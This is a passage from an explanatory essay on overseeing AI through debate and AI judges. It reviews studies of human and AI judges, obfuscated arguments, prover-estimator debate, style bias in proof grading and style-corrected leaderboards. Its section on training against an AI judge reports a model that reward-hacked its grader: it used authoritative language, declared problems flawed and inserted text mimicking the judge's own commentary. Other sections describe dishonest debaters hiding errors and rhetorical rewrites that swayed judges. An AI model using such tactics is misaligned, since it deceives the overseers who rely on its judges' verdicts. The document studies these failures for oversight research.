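Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which an image classifier was the judge. When it saw six randomly chosen pixels of a handwritten digit, it named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, its accuracy was 88.9 per cent. Accuracy fell to 74.4 per cent when the liar did not have to name the wrong digit in advance. The debaters could not fake a pixel, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which true evidence to show. Yudkowsky's clever arguer can also select evidence this way, but in the experiment the honest debater could respond by showing other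 pixels.

People are harder to predict than classifiers. Irving and colleagues worried that judges might believe whatever fitted their existing opinions. They also imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater names a lemma as the first mistake. The judge would then have to rule on a small logical step full of unfamiliar words, and Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy.

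### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise early experiments with people, which used questions about long reading passages. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters read a passage that the judge could not see, and found that debate gave better results than consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used the same arrangement with language models as debaters, and found that making debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate.

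More persuasive consultants had the opposite effect. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, report that Khan's judges agreed with these consultants more often, and so made more mistakes. Persuasive skill therefore seems to help the truthful side more when an opponent can respond. This fits the view that the value of an argument's appeal depends on how the argument was selected. Debate rewards arguments that still convince the judge after a rebuttal, whereas consultancy also rewards those that a rebuttal would have defeated.

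The hidden passage, however, may explain much of this success. Irving and colleagues had suggested hiding information from judges to imitate debates in which the debaters are cleverer than the judge. A debater who has read the passage can supply a fact that settles the question. But readers of Kempe's proof already have every line of it, and to find the error, they must notice that two chains of countries can touch. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges and found that, when nothing was hidden from them, debate did not consistently improve on asking them directly.

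### Judges with strong prior beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate works on people who already have an opinion. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged 121 factual claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. In each session, a participant gave a verdict, spent three rounds reading and questioning either two debaters or one consultant, and then gave a final verdict. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had sources to cite. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

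| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy among mainstream judges and 4.7 points higher among sceptical ones, though the second gap could be due to chance. The first gap is so large because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. Only 39.5 per cent of mainstream judges who started with the right answer kept it after a consultant argued for the wrong one.

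Consultancy did badly partly because the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Going by Rahman and colleagues' figures, judges were right about 84 per cent of the time after hearing a consultant who was right, and 37 per cent after hearing one who was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, judges would be more accurate with a consultant than with debate whenever the consultant was right more than about 70 per cent of the time. Today's models easily do that on many kinds of question. But judges would still accept most of the consultant's wrong answers, and an overseer may care more about those than about average accuracy.

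Rahman and colleagues also compared the judges' confidence with their results using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always claimed to be 50 per cent confident would score 0.25, so the judges' stated confidence after consultancy was less accurate than if they had said 50 per cent every time.

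These judges did worse than Khan's, who scored up to 88 per cent on reading questions. Controversial claims may be harder to settle than questions about a story, because a debater can rarely end the argument by pointing to one sentence.

### Arguments for both answers without a rebuttal

Recchia and colleagues studied the more realistic case of a model that is usually right. They began by reanalysing a 2022 experiment in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a model answered hard questions better than either did alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy raises accuracy, but it doesn't help people catch errors on subjects they don't know, and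 it becomes less useful as models come to know more than people.

In their own first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's initial answers were right on three of each person's four questions, and participants knew it was usually right. Half of them read its arguments for both answers before chatting with it.

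Judges who read both arguments finished with 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 69 per cent for the others, a difference too small to be reliable. The model alone scored 75 per cent. Reading both arguments did help when the model was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. It also made people move less towards the model's answer. A judge who defers less will usually accept fewer wrong answers, but will probably also reject more correct ones.

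In 72 cases, people reached the right answer even though the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they drew contradictory statements from the model, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In 20 others, the model gave the right answer when they asked. An argument with a missing premise would not have produced such contradictions.

In the second experiment, people became more confident in a system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues (2026) stress that their results cover only simple procedures and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. Neither experiment let one side rebut the other, so both are better evidence about presenting two arguments than about debate.

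### People and AI models as judges of the same topics

Carro and colleagues did include rebuttals. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters had no hidden text to quote. Some participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate, while others questioned a single consultant instead.

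Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant change, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which was not significant. However, the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The nine-point gap between the groups at the end could easily be chance, because the percentages imply that they contained only about 90 and 80 people.

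A judge who guessed would have been right half the time, so 57.6 per cent accuracy is modest in absolute terms. Carro and colleagues found that they could get more accurate results from the same judges by using only confident verdicts or by combining several people's verdicts. After reading debates, people who were at least 85 per cent confident were right 75 per cent of the time, but they gave only about a quarter of the verdicts. When verdicts were combined, with more weight given to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Having the judges discuss the debate after reading it did not improve accuracy further.

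The experiment also included AI models as judges. The table shows their accuracy when Carro and colleagues did not tell them what to believe beforehand.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

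Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of the models still ended up far more accurate than the human judges, because they already knew most of the answers. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and that it gave these models little new information. Rahman and colleagues got better results with AI judges that they instructed to reason like particular participants. These judges reached 78.5 per cent accuracy after debate.

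Carro and colleagues also gave some AI judges a false or true general belief about the topic and had them deliberate in panels. When a panel consisted of three copies of the same model, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8 per cent of the time but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 17.7 per cent of the time. When the panel mixed different models and personas, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 18.7 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one 25.8 per cent of the time. Agreement among copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that an argument is sound.

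### Rhetoric inside a debate

If debate protected judges from rhetoric, rewriting one side's speeches without changing the facts should make little difference. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 369 people and four detective stories. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the story. Each side described the scene, made its case and replied to the other.

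Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's later speeches in one of four ways: repeating early information to anchor the judge's opinion, adding logical fallacies, adding jargon, or making the speeches longer. They rewrote the right and wrong sides equally often. Overall, rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

| Change to one side's speeches | Movement towards that side, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
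|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

None of the four changes had a statistically significant effect on its own, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The overall effect is probably larger than an average rewrite would produce, because Liu and colleagues first tested each rewritten debate on six AI judges. They kept it only if it moved at least one judge towards the altered side and none away. But training for approval selects wording in a similar way, so the experiment may still be a fair indication of the risk from trained debaters.

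Whether a side was right had little effect on the verdicts. Judges chose the first speaker 63 per cent of the time when that side was right and 59 per cent of the time when it was wrong, so about 52 per cent of all verdicts were correct. Being right gave a side an advantage of about two points, compared with 8.6 points for rewriting on the same scale. This estimate is rough because there were only four stories, and Liu and colleagues had deliberately picked the innocent suspects whom readers found most suspicious. Even so, lying does not appear to have been much of a handicap in these debates.

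Recognising the rhetoric may have helped judges. After giving their verdicts, 30 per cent correctly identified which side's speeches were biased. These judges had chosen that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other judges. However, they may have been readier to call a side biased because they had already rejected it. Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity.

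The largest estimate was for greater length, the opposite of economy. But the longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so judges may have responded to that instead. Jargon does not make a text easier to read, and neither did Eriksson's meaningless equation.

None of these four studies varied elegance itself. To do so, an experimenter would have to make one debater's argument more economical or unified without changing its correctness, then see whether the opponent's rebuttal removed the advantage.

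### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob won the debate about counting primes because he always knew which part of the range contained the false count. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often keep the opponent from knowing where the error is. They had run debates between people about physics problems and had changed the rules to stop various tricks. For example, to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous words, they let the opponent question a copy of the debater who did not know how the debate had continued. But they found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that both debaters know are wrong somewhere, though neither can say where.

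In a small version of one of their examples, Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. If it were not prime, it would have a factor between 2 and 89, so she supports her claim with 88 smaller ones, each saying that one of the numbers from 2 to 89 does not divide it. Bob uses a standard test. If 8,051 were prime, dividing 2 to the power 8,050 by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is different, so Bob knows that at least one of the smaller claims is false, but he can't tell from the test which one. The false claim is the one about 83, since 8,051 is 83 × 97. A judge who checked one claim at random would have a 1 in 88 chance of finding it.

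Bob could easily try all 88 numbers here. For the product of two primes hundreds of digits long, the test is still quick, but trying every possible factor would take Bob far too long. Alice can keep dividing the range into smaller parts, and each part Bob picks almost certainly contains no factor.

The judge cannot reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can look the same. Alice may give a long, correct argument while Bob falsely says that it must contain an error somewhere. Suppose a judge thinks a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one flawed step. If the judge checks ten steps at random and finds them all correct, the probability that the argument is flawed falls only from 50 to about 47 per cent.

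Barnes and Christiano do not think the example about primes would cause much trouble in practice, because an honest debater could explain why testing a number is easier than factoring it. They found their honest and dishonest physics arguments harder to tell apart. One unfinished honest argument already had about 30 parts, and a judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a part for the honest side to win.

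*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* attributes the difficulty to the fact that an AI system may reach an answer by a short route that people cannot follow. The version people can check is far too long to write out, so the debaters examine only part of it. The post suggests letting the second debater set related problems with a planted answer. In the example about primes, Bob could multiply two large primes of his own and ask Alice to find them. If she could not, her failure to find factors of the original number would mean little. The post says this approach works for some kinds of problems but not others.

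### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that claim. The process repeats until a person can judge what remains. Alice's reward increases with the error in Bob's probability, provided she named the right direction.

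In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of the 88 claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim has a probability of 87/88, or nearly 99 per cent, but Alice's conclusion has a probability of zero because it requires all 88 to be true. To benefit, Alice would have to point to a probability that is badly wrong, which requires knowing the factor. If she picks a claim at random, it is probably true, and Bob's probability for it is off by only 1/88.

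Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, against any dishonest prover, some estimator can avoid losing on average while using computation comparable to the prover's. Developers would still have to find such an estimator through training. The computation needed also rises steeply with the number of parts each claim is split into, so a real debate would have to split claims into a few parts at a time.

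The main drawback is that an honest prover, Alice, can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its parts cannot change the conclusion much. Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. Critics would have to overturn 15 of the 60 to remove the majority. If they chose the 15 at random, each supporting study would have a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned, so an error of a quarter in the probability of each part can reverse the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this as a stability of 4.

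A proof is much more fragile. If a proof needs all of its 60 steps, a single flaw in a random step reverses the conclusion, even though each step has only a 1 in 60 chance of being the flawed one. Its score on the same stability measure is 60, and a higher score means less stability. The estimator can defeat such a proof by expressing a little doubt about every step, even if all the steps are right. The procedure therefore avoids falsely accepting obfuscated arguments partly by wrongly rejecting sound arguments that it cannot distinguish from them.

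Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and using their procedure for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They leave systematic errors in human judgement to future work. The final judge could still prefer the longer or more technical speech, as the judges of the detective debates may have done.

Their own paper also shows how easily proofs go wrong. The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error because the definition of stability was wrong. Three researchers, now co-authors, found the error and repaired the proof.

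### Distrust of short arguments

Penalizing short arguments, as an overseer might after learning from Perron's argument, would encourage authors to write the kind that debate handles worst: long arguments whose errors are hard to locate. An opponent who notices that a short argument omits a premise can name it in one sentence, and the judge can ask for a proof of it. But when a long argument has one bad step among thousands, an opponent may know that the argument is wrong without being able to point to the error. Training for approval would make the problem worse if judges also find longer speeches more convincing.

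A short argument can be hard to refute, as Kempe's proof showed, and a long one can survive errors. Errors in Appel and Haken's proof could usually be repaired, and one bad study does not overturn a majority of 60 to 30. Extra length makes an argument safer when it adds independent support, but when it only adds steps that must all be right, it creates more places where an error could go unnoticed.

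## Whether AI judges are swayed by style

Developers often replace human judges with AI models, which can read far more than people. Longer or more technical speeches seemed to sway the people who judged the detective debates, and AI judges may have similar weaknesses. Mathematics is a good place to look for these weaknesses because researchers can compare an AI judge's verdicts with expert graders' verdicts.

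### Flawed proofs that AI judges pass

In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five AI models write proofs for 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs, and seven AI judges graded them too. A proof needed a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 to pass. The experts passed 67.7 per cent. The table applies the published rates to 100 typical proofs, of which the experts would pass 68 and fail 32.

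| AI judge | Proofs passed, out of 100 | Passed although experts failed them, out of 32 | Failed although experts passed them, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74 | 12 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 13 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 24 | 2 |

DeepSeek-V3 passed almost as many proofs as the experts did, but partly because the proofs it wrongly passed offset those it wrongly failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge overall, accepted 38 per cent of the proofs that the experts failed. Some of these had only one small, isolated mistake, which gave them a score of 0.75 and counted as a failure.

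The errors also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues think this is because experts accept a standard calculation with some steps left out, while the AI judges require every step. If so, these judges penalise brevity even when it is harmless.

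When Gonzalez and colleagues let AI judges write a critique as well as give a score, the critiques often identified serious mathematical errors in proofs that the judges still passed or scored generously. Helping a judge notice errors may therefore not be enough to stop it from passing flawed proofs.

### Dense notation

Dense notation can make a flawed proof look rigorous. Gonzalez and colleagues compared the density of mathematical notation in each proof with the judges' scores. The correlation was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick. For GPT-5.2 Pro it was −0.036, which could easily be chance.

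The two positive correlations are small. They account for 2.9 and 2.5 per cent of the variation in scores, so the density of a proof's notation alone predicts almost nothing about its score. With more than 1,300 proofs, though, even correlations this weak are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The results also do not show that notation caused the higher scores, because the denser proofs may have been better. Proofs about differential equations tend to contain many formulas, and two of the five models passed every problem in that subject. Combinatorial proofs often rely more on words, and most of the models did much worse on them. A judge that scored only correctness would then still give denser proofs higher scores. Gonzalez and colleagues adjusted for proof quality when they tested whether judges favoured models from their own family, and found an effect of at most 0.033 points. They describe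 no such adjustment in their analysis of notation.

GPT-5.2 Pro's result is some evidence that the other two judges were biased. Its scores followed the experts' fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.69, so they should have risen with density too if denser proofs had been better. But it may have been slightly biased against heavy notation, which would have hidden the effect. An experimenter could settle this by writing a dense and a plain version of each proof and having the same judges grade both.

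*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed only the wording of mathematical solutions. Persuasive language raised AI judges' scores for wrong solutions.

Dense notation usually makes a proof harder to read, and it is not the same as elegance. A judge that rewards it makes the same kind of mistake as Eriksson's readers, who were impressed by a meaningless equation.

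### Sophisticated frameworks

A framework that organises a whole proof is closer to unity. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, found that an AI grader could give such frameworks too much credit. Experts scored 435 AI-written solutions to competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7. The best AI grader took the middle score from five runs of OpenAI's o3 model, which was given a correct solution and a marking scheme for each problem. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average.

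Ma and colleagues then read 50 solutions on which at least two of the five runs had differed from the experts' score by two points or more. The grader tended to score a solution too high when the solution followed the structure of the marking scheme or used a sophisticated framework, such as a specially built transformation, even if its central claims were false. It also treated fatal errors as small gaps in the explanation. It scored solutions too low about as often, for example by marking them down for not justifying trivial steps.

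This is the closest that research on proof grading comes to showing that AI judges overvalue elegance. But Ma and colleagues looked for explanations only among solutions the grader had scored incorrectly. Sophisticated frameworks may have been just as common among those it scored correctly, in which case they would not explain the errors. Collections of famous failed proofs have the same weakness, since they leave out the proofs that succeeded.

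o3's grading depended heavily on having the correct solution and marking scheme. Without them, it gave the weakest proofs (those scoring 0 to 2) an average of 1.7 points too many, and it gave the strongest proofs 0.8 points fewer than when it had them. Its scores therefore separated good proofs from bad ones less clearly. An overseer judging new research has no correct solution to give the AI judge.

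### A grading rule that ignores the mathematics

Style can predict correctness very well in one collection of proofs and be useless in another. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a deliberately silly rule. A proof counted as right only if it contained a row of three dashes and the problem did not contain the word "triangle". On a collection of AI-written proofs that people had graded, the rule was right 65 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1 was right 61 per cent.

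The rule worked because the models that wrote the proofs often failed at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, often separated sections with dashes. Dashes were therefore evidence of correctness in this collection, with a likelihood ratio above 1, but they would stop being evidence if every model started using them. An AI judge that learns from such a collection could come to favor elegance in the same way, and elegance could stop being evidence of correctness just as easily.

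To detect this kind of shortcut, Mahdavi and colleagues built a second test from problems with numerical answers, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem. They then trained a judge on about 3,000 graded proofs. After training, 54 per cent of the new competition proofs it accepted were correct, up from 23 per cent. But on the balanced test, 63 per cent of the solutions it accepted had the right answer, up from 60 per cent, a difference within the noise. The judge had also become much stricter, accepting 17 per cent of the solutions with right answers, down from 67 per cent.

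Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge learned to recognise the style of bad proofs, such as missing justifications, without getting better at following the mathematics. This is plausible, though noticing missing justifications is useful in itself. A solution can also reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, so the judge may have been right to reject some solutions with correct answers.

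GPT-5 judged 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, had written the proofs, and all 48 contained critical errors. GPT-5 accepted seven of them. Giving it a correct solution or taking a majority vote of five judgements did not fix this.

GPT-5 was right about 41 of the 48 proofs, or 85 per cent, but how far a judge's acceptances can be trusted also depends on how many of the proofs it sees are sound. Suppose a judge accepts every sound proof and 15 per cent of flawed ones. If half the proofs are sound, 87 per cent of those it accepts are sound. If only one proof in a hundred is sound, the figure is about 6 per cent. The second case is the one that applies when a developer generates hundreds of attempts at a very hard problem and keeps those the judge accepts.

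These judges are several releases old. Newer models are much better at mathematics and should therefore be better graders, since Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges do badly on problems they could not solve themselves. But as models improve, the proofs that most need judging also get harder, and an overseer weaker than the model it supervises will keep encountering problems it cannot solve.

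### Training against an AI judge

In all of this research, the models that wrote the proofs had not learned what their particular judge liked. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model does. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged. It read each solution eight times, and the share of favourable verdicts was the reward. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure training progress.

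When the model argued alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts became steadily less related to whether the answer was right. The model had learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed, and to insert passages written to look like the judge's own commentary. By 60 per cent of the way through training, nearly every solution contained such a passage. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. These tactics are not elegant, and many would probably not fool a person, but training reinforced whatever worked on this judge.

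Kenton and colleagues then added a critic by training the same model to argue that a solution was wrong. In that role, they rewarded it more the more often the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy no longer collapsed. The critic learned to convince the judge by pointing out steps that the solution had skipped or left unjustified. This is encouraging because an elegant argument hides omissions better than it hides other errors. The critic also learned to quibble about ambiguous wording, but this seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

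The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent when it argued alone and at 74.7 per cent with a critic. It reached 77.3 per cent when the reward was based on the correct answers. Using a fallible judge therefore lowered peak accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, and the critic recovered 2.1 of them, or 45 per cent. This gain is modest, but comparing the peaks understates the critic's benefit. A developer without the correct answers cannot see when accuracy peaks and would probably train for too long, which does much less harm with a critic.

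In early experiments with no length limit, the critic came to write much longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising criticisms longer than a set limit, which was at most 150 words. They think a trained critic will exploit the judge unless something prevents it, but they acknowledge that a short limit can keep the critic from explaining a subtle error.

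Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster exploitation than showing it one, because it chose between them partly on grounds other than correctness. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps, a format that looks easy to check, led to a lower peak and a rapid decline.

The experiment measured only whether the final answer was right. A solution that reached the right answer by a flawed or incomplete argument counted as a success, as Steiner's argument would have. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a critic makes the reasoning more complete.

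### Which errors a critic removes

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, separated the two kinds of error. They did not train the models. In each of five pairings, a stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In the debate condition, there was also a critic, which could agree with the proposer. In the comparison condition, a form of consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic.

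In three pairings, the critic reduced the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while wrong rejections stayed about the same. One of these pairings had Gemini 3.1 Pro as the stronger model and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. For example, a critic could point to a specific input on which a program failed, and the judge could check it.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its presence led the judge to check the answer for itself far less often and to treat the critic's opinion as evidence. Carro and colleagues' AI judges, which mostly knew the answers already, likewise gained little from debate.

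Even where the critic helped, most false acceptances remained if the judge had many to begin with, and the critic did not reduce wrong rejections. Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptances more harmful in training, because a model learns from them that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a wrong rejection only withholds a reward. But this is true only if wrong rejections are fairly rare. The unrestrained critic in Kenton and colleagues' early experiments won almost every time, and a model whose solutions are all rejected learns nothing about which were good. Their main measure of the judge's reliability combines both kinds of error, so it does not show which kind the critic reduced.

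Both critics were allowed to agree, but their training differed, which probably matters. Elasky and colleagues' critic had no training that rewarded rejection. Kenton and colleagues told theirs to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded it for winning, and it learned to ignore the instruction.

The two papers also differ on whether further rounds of argument help. Elasky and colleagues found that a single criticism gave nearly all the benefit. Kenton and colleagues found the same with their usual judge, but letting the first model reply to the critic helped when they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict.

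### Research proposals

A developer can compare a numerical answer with the right one, run a program, or have a computer check a formal proof. Developers have no such test for whether a research proposal is a good idea, so they have to rely on expert opinion, which style may influence more.

AI judges can be very lenient towards unsound proposals. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the open model Llama 3.3 70B recognised every proposal that experts considered sound but caught only 5.4 per cent of the unsound ones. More aggressive instructions raised the share of unsound proposals it caught to 55.6 per cent but lowered the share of sound ones it recognised to 74.4 per cent.

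A judge who relied on presentation would overrate AI-written proposals. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in how likely the experts thought they were to succeed.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and gave the two proposals clearly different scores.

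The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60 per cent of the time, plus or minus about ten points. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree 77 per cent of the time.

These labels record what experts preferred, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. Before the discussions and without any filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the models wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. Both the researchers and the models might have judged better with more time and resources.

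Baig and colleagues identified two reasons for the models' errors. First, swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Second, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 matched 69 per cent of the labels on the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies that it matched only about four of the other 18. When the researchers hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. Neither reason concerns elegance, which the study did not measure, but a proposal that neatly answers the question has an obvious surface appeal.

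Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models at general agentic work. The lowest score was about 41 per cent. Baig and colleagues caution that it is difficult to rank the models with so few pairs.

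## Ways to discount elegance and what they cost

Instructions did not stop the AI judges from favouring safety proposals that neatly answered the question, but hiding the question made the judges more accurate. Similarly, an overseer who wants elegance to count for less can ask judges to ignore an argument's appeal, or can change what they see or how their verdicts count.

### Warnings

A warning takes the least effort of these methods. Before each verdict, the overseer reminds the judge that a smooth argument may be wrong and asks the judge to assess the reasoning separately from the wording. A similar caution reduced the effect of rhyme on people's judgements of sayings, but the sayings were single sentences. Nobody appears to have tested warnings on people who judge whole arguments.

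A warned judge may just become stricter about everything. In *SoundnessBench*, harsher instructions had this effect on Llama 3.3. The added strictness is worthwhile if half of all proposals are unsound. But if only one in ten is, then out of every 100 proposals, the judge catches five more unsound ones and rejects 23 more sound ones. A warning also leaves judges to decide how much to discount elegance, so two conscientious judges may apply very different discounts.

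### Style control in rankings

Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous AI answers, corrects for style after people have voted. Its rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for style:

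log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γz

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the weight that voters give it. A regression finds the strengths and the weight that best fit all the votes, so each β estimates how strong a model would be if both answers had the same style. For length, z starts from the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Li and colleagues also included headings, bold text and lists.

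With this correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length mattered far more than formatting. A later LMArena analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, gives length a weight of 0.238 and headings a weight of 0.029. Between equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in length raises a model's chance of winning from 50 to about 56 per cent, and a one-unit advantage in headings raises it to about 51 per cent.

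The correction can also remove credit that an answer deserves. Suppose model A wins 64 per cent of its votes against model B, and its answers are always one unit longer. The correction lowers A's expected share to about 58 per cent. That is right if the extra length is padding, but wrong if it consists of steps missing from B's answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data are observational and that a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

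Arena still uses style control, according to its *FAQ*, and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows how much upkeep such corrections need. In August 2025 Arena made the uncorrected model the default for search again, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 it added terms for two new biases in one set of votes, including a preference for the answer on the left. Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another ranking, which corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

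Competition can make a correction necessary where none was needed before. The designers of AlpacaEval, a ranking with an AI judge, at first did not correct for length and style because people showed similar biases. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that after the ranking came into use as a leaderboard, it became clear that AI systems could exploit the judge's biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people. This fits the view that the value of an attractive feature depends on how developers selected for it. A correction also covers only the features that someone thought to measure. When LMArena added emoji and emotional tone to its corrections, Grok-3 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

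Even a well-corrected ranking measures only which model people prefer, so an overseer can't use it to tell whether a particular argument is right. To correct verdicts on arguments, researchers would need a large collection of arguments that experts had graded for correctness. They could then estimate how much style affects acceptance among equally good arguments. They would also need to measure elegance itself, because correcting for length lowers the scores of long answers and so favours economy, which is part of elegance.

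### One plain style for every argument

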